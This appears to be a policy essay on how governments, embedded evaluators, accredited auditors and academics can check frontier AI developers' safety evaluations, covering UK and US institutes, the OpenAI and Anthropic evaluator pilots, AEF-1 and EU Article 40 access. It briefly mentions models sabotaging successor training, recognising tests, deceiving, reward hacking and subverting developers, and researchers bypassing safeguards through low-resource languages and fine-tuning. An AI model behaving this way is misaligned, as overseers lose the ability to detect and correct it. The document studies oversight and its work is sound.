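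The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access. During that time, the institute could have tested the publicly released models only with their safeguards on and after everyone else had them, and it could not have tested Mythos 5.1 at all.

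In this case the US government interrupted voluntary access, whereas people usually worry that a developer will withdraw it when it dislikes the findings. A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments could obey the US government and launch in Britain later. The law would then have delayed the model for British customers without giving British testers access any sooner.

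### Pressure from above

CAISI has had a worse year than its British counterpart. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

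Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, but informal reporting is a particular problem for a reviewer because it leaves few records. If a finding changed between the test and the announcement, outsiders would struggle to find out who changed it.

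All three bills would put their new regulator in the same department, so a new statute would not by itself limit White House influence over it. Fixed terms for the director and a duty to publish a summary of each evaluation would probably help more than a new name or a larger office.

### When the state wants the capability

Governments buy and use hacking tools, and their intelligence agencies look for the same software flaws that a capable model can find. A government that tests such a model may therefore want to use it. This gives the government reason to take the result seriously in private, perhaps more than a developer has, but also to describe it vaguely in public and keep the model from other countries.

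Some of the US government's actions fit this description, though they could also be ordinary caution. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reported that the government had stopped Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An official who decides both how dangerous a model is and who may have it can use the danger assessment to justify restricting access. Outsiders who see only the restriction cannot tell whether the danger was real.

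This conflict of interest is weaker in biology. A government has little legitimate use for a model that helps novices make pathogens, and its interest in stopping attacks is close to the public's. A government institute's review of a biology evaluation therefore deserves more trust than its review of a cyber evaluation, if the staff are equally competent.

### Too few people

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News. The British institute has hired well despite paying less than private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. After the August accident, several of its teams had to work on security.

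A short-staffed institute can use outside expertise. CAISSI did this with Scale, a private company that published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the test should help government agencies judge these risks in AI models. The arrangement saves public money, but Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Someone with no financial interest in the industry ought to check whether the questions favour any developer, which again requires government staff.

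### Secret standards

Even a well-staffed, independent institute is a problem for the public if nobody can examine its methods. The American framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to withhold the tasks in a cyber test, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency runs the tests, how long it has to run them, or what result would lead it to object.

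In a September letter to the US Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for mandatory evaluations that are independent and transparent (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments extend only as far as companies allow. A law could make testing mandatory without making it transparent. The British institute, by contrast, cannot require tests but regularly publishes its work. It releases Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so outsiders can check the software for mistakes even when they cannot see the questions.

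### Unpublished discoveries about encryption

Around the start of December 2026, US and UK officials asked people to act on unpublished evidence. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the concern was unpublished discoveries affecting encryption now in use. These discoveries are separate from the lattice cryptography results that Anthropic published that week. American officials urged a faster switch to newer methods but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

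The secrecy is easy to defend because banks, hospitals and governments will need years to replace old encryption, and a published method of attack could be used against them in the meantime. But a hospital that has to pay for the replacement cannot tell whether the danger is two years away or twenty, and it has to trust an agency that both breaks and protects codes.

The NSA's history gives reasons both for and against trusting it. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks used for decades. IBM and the NSA would not explain some of the design, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and the unexplained parts turned out to protect against it. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994)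 that the designers had known about the method. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept quiet because explaining the design would have revealed the method.

The second case had the opposite outcome. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST, the parent body of CAISI, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The next year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it could hold a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA appeared to have planted the weakness. NIST then withdrew its approval.

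In both cases the design was public even though the reasons were secret, so outsiders eventually worked out what had happened. With the 2026 warnings, outsiders likewise cannot check why the old encryption is in danger, but any cryptographer can examine the published standards meant to replace it. Governments had also been advising the switch for years, so an organisation that believes the warning and turns out to be wrong has mostly just spent the money early. Accepting a secret warning would be much less reasonable if the recommended remedy were also secret or gave the government new powers.

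AI evaluations do not always offer such an easy precaution. If an institute announced, without giving evidence, that a model was safe to release and was mistaken, people who relied on its word could not undo the harm. The government's word is therefore a better reason to take a precaution than to drop one.

### Would several countries be more believable?

If a single government might slant its findings, one remedy is for several to test the same model. In 2024 the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results together. In 2025 a larger group, including the institutes of Singapore, Japan and the UK, jointly tested AI agents for problems such as fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks.

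Joint testing can catch honest mistakes as well as bias, but only to the extent that the testers are independent. Suppose each of two institutes has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they use the same questions, the same prompts and the same week of access, the chance is closer to 30%, and their agreement raises confidence without adding much evidence. Several institutes already use the testing software Inspect, which makes results easier to compare. They would be wise to share the software but write their own tasks.

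The same reasoning applies to national interests. Britain's confirmation of the encryption warning adds some credibility, but the two countries' intelligence agencies are close partners and may have relied on the same evidence. Agreement between governments that distrust each other would be far more convincing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower, the US or China. Its technical reputation supports that, but after the events of September other countries may doubt how far it can act without Washington's consent.

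Rival states could start with open-weight models, which each can download without permission. A Chinese and an American institute could test GLM-5.2 separately and publish their results on the same day. Closed models are harder because a developer would be reluctant to give a foreign government's institute an unrestricted hacking model, and its own government would probably forbid it. A secure enclave like the one Google DeepMind piloted might eventually let a foreign institute run its own cyber tests without receiving the model, once the technique can handle more than simple prompts.

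Joint testing best counters accusations of national bias when each institute can publish its own conclusion, including a dissent. If the partners must agree on one text, the most powerful one can weaken it without readers knowing. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and one of the four principles he proposed is independent verification of how developers manage risks. The G20 includes the US and China, so the negotiations will show whether either would let the other's experts check its leading models.

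## Accredited auditors and evaluators inside companies

Private organisations can also check a developer's evaluations, and in the autumn of 2026 the leading companies promised to allow much more of this checking. An auditor compares a developer's claims and practices with a standard and reports whether they meet it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, ideally with the same access as senior staff, and can look for problems that no standard covers.

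The jobs of auditor and evaluator overlap. Under the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators would try to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims, much as an auditor would. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of just confirming the ones the company picked. This difference matters most when the standard is weak, because an auditor can truthfully certify that a developer followed its own policy on biological weapons even if the policy is poor.

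A private reviewer can also help a developer that has nothing to hide. If a company wants to show that its training did not produce a deceptive model, the evidence may be too sensitive to publish. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can examine it and report only the conclusion. One evaluator can work for several developers, so each of them doesn't have to develop the same rare skills. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs better than an outsider feasibly could.

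### Is testing the finished model too late?

Apollo Research gives three reasons for auditors to start before the final version of a model is ready. A model can do harm while only the company is using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal those procedures. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

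Apollo has an interest in this argument. It was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument in September, and OpenAI took it on as one in November. But the July attack on Hugging Face supports the first two points regardless of Apollo's interest. The attack came out of internal testing, mostly with an unreleased model, so an evaluator who arrived just before a release would have been too late.

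The argument is weaker for biology. A novice cannot use a model to help make a pathogen until they have access to it, so testing a nearly finished version can still be early enough if the evaluator has more than a week. The main exceptions are employees who misuse early access and thieves who steal the weights before release.

### The September letter

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed embedding outside evaluators to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered the evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

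Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.
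2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and have a direct line to the company's board. Before publication a developer may ask for redactions, but this process must have a time limit and may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
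4. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unwelcome finding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the highly privileged employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Exceptions may protect the data of customers and other third parties.

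The third condition is loose because a developer can describe almost anything about its models as intellectual property. The time limit should stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely, but the letter doesn't require the developer to release the removed passages later.

### AEF-1 and the conflicts it misses

The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, as an example of how to write such conditions down. The standard, about 19 pages long, includes a checklist that evaluators fill in so that readers can see how independent the work was. Its conditions include that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. Early adopters were METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce.

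Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers the standard full of loopholes. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff work "simultaneously" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can honestly answer no. The scientific journal PNAS counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. The clause on control applies only to the developer under review, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaching it, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held.

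Some of these gaps have already mattered. While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but a reader who looked only at the checklist answer would have missed the job talks.

Evaluators could reply that the field is small and that many of the people who understand a developer's tests have worked for one. Banning them all would exclude much of the available expertise. Bak-Coleman describes a less drastic rule from American cardiology, where an expert with ties to a company may join a panel's discussion but may not vote on recommendations affecting its products. An evaluator who is negotiating a job could similarly help with the analysis and leave the conclusions to colleagues. AEF-1 could adopt that rule with few drawbacks.

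### An engagement from contract to report

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of an engagement that Transluce will document under AEF-1. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced this engagement on November 16, along with three others with Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

OpenAI selected the four organisations, and it must also approve each member of Transluce's team, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen outsiders before giving them access to its models, but OpenAI could also use this power to reject a known critic. If it published how many people it rejected and why, such misuse would be easier to spot.

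The contract covers six weeks on site from early December. Transluce and its staff take no payment, while OpenAI supplies devices, workspace and computing power. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside the company, and read their raw written reasoning. It can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce says this is not "employee-level" access. It can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

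Transluce's main task is to judge whether OpenAI's own tests would catch behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task). It may also run some of its own evaluations. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, Transluce can go to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly.

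OpenAI receives the draft before publication. A developer might want three things at this point, and the rules should treat them separately. It may want to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues think it should have a structured chance to do so, without undue influence on the conclusions. It may want to remove confidential information. Or it may want time to fix the problems the evaluators found. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has made such time one of its seven principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense when the finding is a security flaw that an attacker could use, but much less sense when the finding is that a developer drew the wrong conclusion from its own data.

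Transluce keeps editorial control of the final report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The second restriction is more serious, because detecting problems early, in unreleased models, is a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. The board's committee will still receive the complete findings.

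### What readers got from METR's work at Anthropic

METR has already finished an engagement of this kind. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no money but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

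In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, as the evaluators disclose, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

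Two critics had foreseen this kind of trouble. Amodei said in September that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

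Anthropic said the passages were removed because they could accelerate other developers. This is a commercial reason, but it may also be a safety reason, since the assessment was about the danger of AI progress speeding up. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive counted. Chiodo's verdict still seems too harsh, because readers learned the main conclusion and how much of the support for it was missing. It would help if someone acceptable to both sides read the removed passages and confirmed that each one met the agreed grounds for removal.

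### Access to people

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. The OpenAI pilots restrict this access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

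According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule protects readers from gossip presented as fact, but an employee who describes a problem nobody wrote down may have no way to get it into the report.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman's promise was not limited to a pilot.

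More contact with employees can make auditors less independent. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo wants auditors to spend time with employees, but also describes auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Splitting the team could keep some of the contact and some of the independence. Some members would work on site and conduct the interviews, while others who had never met the staff would read the evidence and decide on the conclusions.

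### Do evaluators who depend on access stay quiet?

A developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back, and Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure. It applies even to evaluators who take no money, as in Transluce's pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose the follow-up if OpenAI resents the first report.

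Evaluators who depend on companies for access can still disagree with them publicly, as a recent case shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement in November, when it was about to start work inside OpenAI and presumably hoped to return to Anthropic.

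Apollo has been blunter. It was supposed to send six people to OpenAI for four months to check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong testing did not bring this behaviour out, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

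OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models". The plural supports Apollo's complaint if Meinke's description is accurate, but "selected" gave OpenAI wide discretion over which models to share. The two sides could have avoided much of the argument by naming the models and training runs in the contract.

Apollo could complain in public because it had negotiated the right to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions and limitations of its work was an essential part of the pilot. This right also gives Apollo some protection against retaliation, since people would notice if OpenAI dropped it soon after a public dispute.

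Evaluators may still soften their findings to keep a relationship with a developer, and readers cannot see what was left out. METR and Apollo are well known enough to risk a dispute, but a new organisation with a single client might not be. It would be safer if developers did not decide whether evaluators are let in, for example if a regulator could send them, as the EU's AI Office already can.

### The White House Accord

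Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They agreed to monitor risks with an internal team, set up controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. The Accord is voluntary and at first set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in early December.

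| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

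A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due.

The larger gap is that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai makes this criticism in *Fortune* (*Schellman CEO*, 2026) and warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from stricter rules about credentials. This is a reason to doubt whether accredited firms are the best people for the work, but not to doubt that the gap exists.

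OpenAI's pilots show how much room the companies have in how they meet their commitments. OpenAI says the pilots fulfill its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Yet Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Bak-Coleman adds that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire may do valuable work, but it is hard to call it the independent check on OpenAI that the September letter intended.

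The pilots also leave out much of what dangerous capability evaluations are meant to test. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models act against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. None of the four organisations is assigned to check OpenAI's biological weapons tests. A company could therefore have met every deadline by the end of January without any outsider having checked its biological weapons tests.

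The best defence of the Accord's vagueness is that nobody yet knows which kind of review works best, and a strict definition in 2026 might have excluded either the accountants or the research groups. Desai accepts that each has skills the other lacks, since technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence. Still, the companies could have left that question open and agreed to disclose whom they hired, on what terms and to check which claims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen here if customers and officials assume a company is safe because it has an auditor.

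### What accreditation would involve

Accreditation is formal recognition by a competent body that a reviewer meets set standards, and the body can withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for auditors of leading AI companies, with endorsements for particular specialities, so an organisation might qualify to audit cybersecurity but not biology. Krywko reports that there is no standard yet for a rigorous audit, so someone would have to write one before accrediting anybody.

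Brundage and colleagues propose that the evaluation field set up the accreditation programme and that policymakers create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to oversee it. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. That board registers the firms that audit companies listed in the US, inspects samples of their work, and can fine a firm or revoke its registration. The AI version would write its own standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues hope that a body outside government could keep up with the industry and that government approval would give it legitimacy. The approval would also give politicians a way to interfere, which is a real concern after the White House's dealings with its own testing centre in 2026.

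The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of the riskiest models should have, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office can appoint evaluators itself, so its requirements could work much like accreditation even without a separate accrediting body.

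An accreditor would need to examine an applicant's skill, independence and security. Conflicts of interest and secure storage are fairly easy to check from records and site visits. Skill is harder to check, because a CV does not show whether a team can bring out a model's hidden abilities. Accreditors of medical laboratories test skill by sending samples whose contents they already know. An AI accreditor could similarly train a model to conceal a harmless but difficult skill and see whether the applicant finds it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, a requirement that would count against small applicants. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot cover.

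An evaluator should lose its accreditation if it hides a conflict of interest or leaks a hazardous transcript. If it misses a dangerous ability, the accreditor should ask whether its methods were sound for their time rather than withdraw accreditation automatically, since good evaluators will sometimes miss one too. For accidents, which fall between these cases, the accreditor could order the evaluator to pause its riskiest tests until it had fixed the problem, much as the UK AI Security Institute chose to do after its own accident in August.

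The accounting comparison has limits. American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and auditors work from detailed accounting rules that change little from year to year. AI auditors have no comparable rules, and there are so few of them that withdrawing one organisation's accreditation might leave nobody to do its work. That would tempt an accreditor to be lenient.

### Who should pay?

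A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the American accounting board, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Copying that model would put AI auditors under a supervisor without removing their main financial reason to please developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

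| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | Quick to arrange, and the company creating the risk bears the cost | The reviewer wants the next contract |
| Pooled fund | The fund, or the reviewer itself | No single developer can cut off the money | Donors may have interests of their own, and the money may run out |
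| Levy on developers | Depends on the law | Steady funding that an angry developer cannot stop | Needs a law, and does little if developers still choose |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | Developers cannot shop around | Needs a law and a regulator that is competent and hard to lean on |

METR and Transluce took no payment for their embedded work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still need funding. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and a donor whose fortune depends on Anthropic's share price is not neutral about Anthropic. A pooled fund would dilute any one donor's influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to provide accreditation, funding and independence. That would be simpler for evaluators,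 but it would give one organisation control over which evaluators may work and which get paid.

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories kept that system and others were randomly assigned an auditor. The assigned auditors earned a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

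The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It suggests that changing who pays the auditor may not be enough. A levy combined with assignment by a regulator would come closest to the Gujarat scheme, and seems the best long-term arrangement of the four for leading AI models. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. A technician can take a second reading at a chimney in an afternoon, but a second team would need several more weeks and much the same access as the first to recheck a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

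## Structured access for academic researchers

University researchers can spend two years on a question that nobody commissioned, whereas government institutes answer to ministers and private evaluators depend on developers for access. Developers could let academics check evaluations through structured access, which means controlled use of a model or its records, through an interface or at a secure site, without receiving a copy of the model.

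Academics would bring methods that evaluation teams often lack. A specialist in educational testing could work out whether a virology question set measures one ability or several. A sociologist who has observed laboratory work may know which steps people learn only by doing them, and therefore where a novice following a written protocol would get stuck.

Outside researchers have already found flaws in commercial models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples. Some researchers got past safeguards by using languages with little training data, and others removed a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

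Academics can also build a career on showing that someone else was wrong, which a developer's employees can rarely do. But a paper that finds a developer's test sound is harder to publish than one that finds serious flaws, so academics will probably neglect dull claims that need checking. Journals could reduce this bias by accepting checks for publication before anyone knows the results.

### Why universities are harder to admit

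Academics need to publish their work, unlike contractors, who can deliver a confidential memo. University teams are often large, and doctoral students join and leave mid-project. Many departments have weaker information security than a developer would accept from its own staff.

Researchers' nationality can also limit access. Under the temporary US ban on releasing Anthropic's latest models to foreign nationals, a laboratory with students from ten countries would have had to exclude most of its members or do without the models.

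*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, concludes that security and privacy risks make it necessary to vet researchers and monitor their access. Universities can work under such rules. In the US, anyone at a university must pass a federal background check before handling the most dangerous pathogens.

### An access scheme, step by step

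When social media companies control researchers' access to their data, they can withdraw it. Twitter, now X, ended its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can ask these companies directly for public data. A regulator decides who qualifies for non-public data, which is more like the records of an AI evaluation.

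Researchers apply through an online portal that opened in late October 2025. They can submit the application to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the company has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. To help applicants, companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, and researchers may also ask for data the catalogues leave out. An AI developer could publish a similar catalogue of the evaluations it ran on each version of a model without revealing anything hazardous.

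The regulator then vets the person and the project together. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) gives seven conditions:

1. The applicant belongs to a research organisation, which can be a civil society group that does scientific research.
2. The applicant is independent of commercial interests.
3. The application discloses who funds the research.
4. The applicant can keep the data secure and confidential.
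5. The project needs the data requested, for the period requested, and the request is proportionate.
6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or a company's measures against them.
7. The applicant will publish the results free of charge.

Disclosing a commercial interest is not enough to meet the second condition. That makes it stricter than AEF-1, which relies on disclosure for several kinds of conflict. A similar rule for AI would force a regulator to decide whether a laboratory is still independent of a developer after accepting free computing credits from it.

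If the application succeeds, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the conditions of access. The company may have to send less sensitive data to the researcher, while more sensitive data can stay in a secure environment run by the company or a third party. NTIA also thinks the level of access should vary, depending on the question being investigated. Inputs and outputs may be enough to show that a system discriminates unlawfully, but commenters told the agency that assessing malicious use of advanced AI may require much more access.

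The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), from the European Commission's research service, explain that commercial considerations should not automatically lead to refusal. Such considerations are a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, for example by adding security requirements. The company can ask for mediation, but the regulator still decides. Under such a rule, an AI developer that called its transcripts trade secrets might have to set up a reading room for researchers, but it could not withhold the transcripts on that ground alone.

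The law firm Matheson notes that researchers face monitoring throughout their work and can lose access at any time. The company cannot restrict which analytical tools they use unless the regulator's conditions allow it. In an AI scheme, the regulator or a neutral host should do the monitoring so that the developer does not see the test questions.

Someone should check all output before it leaves a secure site. Statistical offices that let academics work on confidential records examine each table to make sure it does not identify anyone. Article 40 deals with much of this in advance by requiring applicants to explain how they will publish without exposing personal data. For a biology evaluation, a biosecurity specialist would have to read the draft itself, and the developer should not have the final say on cuts.

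According to Coimisiún na Meán, researchers vetted under Article 40 need a new application to add a colleague or to use the same data for a second project. Article 40 fits academic life worst at publication, because researchers may not share the data with peer reviewers, who would have to judge a paper without seeing the evidence behind it. An AI scheme could avoid this by letting the journal nominate two reviewers, whom the regulator would vet and admit to the same secure site.

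### Results so far

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, asked for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and was rejected on February 19, 2026, for failing five of the seven conditions.

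The applicants could not prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that made the decision. They had also said too little about their independence, their security, their need for the data, and what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared the application much as they would a grant proposal, and concluded that it was a legal procedure requiring help from a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. They still think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. But a small college with little legal support is unlikely to meet requirements that three well-informed academics at established universities could not.

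Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller also found the companies' data catalogues superficial.

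Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. They probably mistook an application for an approval, because AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had filed a request, and Weller spoke 12 days after their article appeared.

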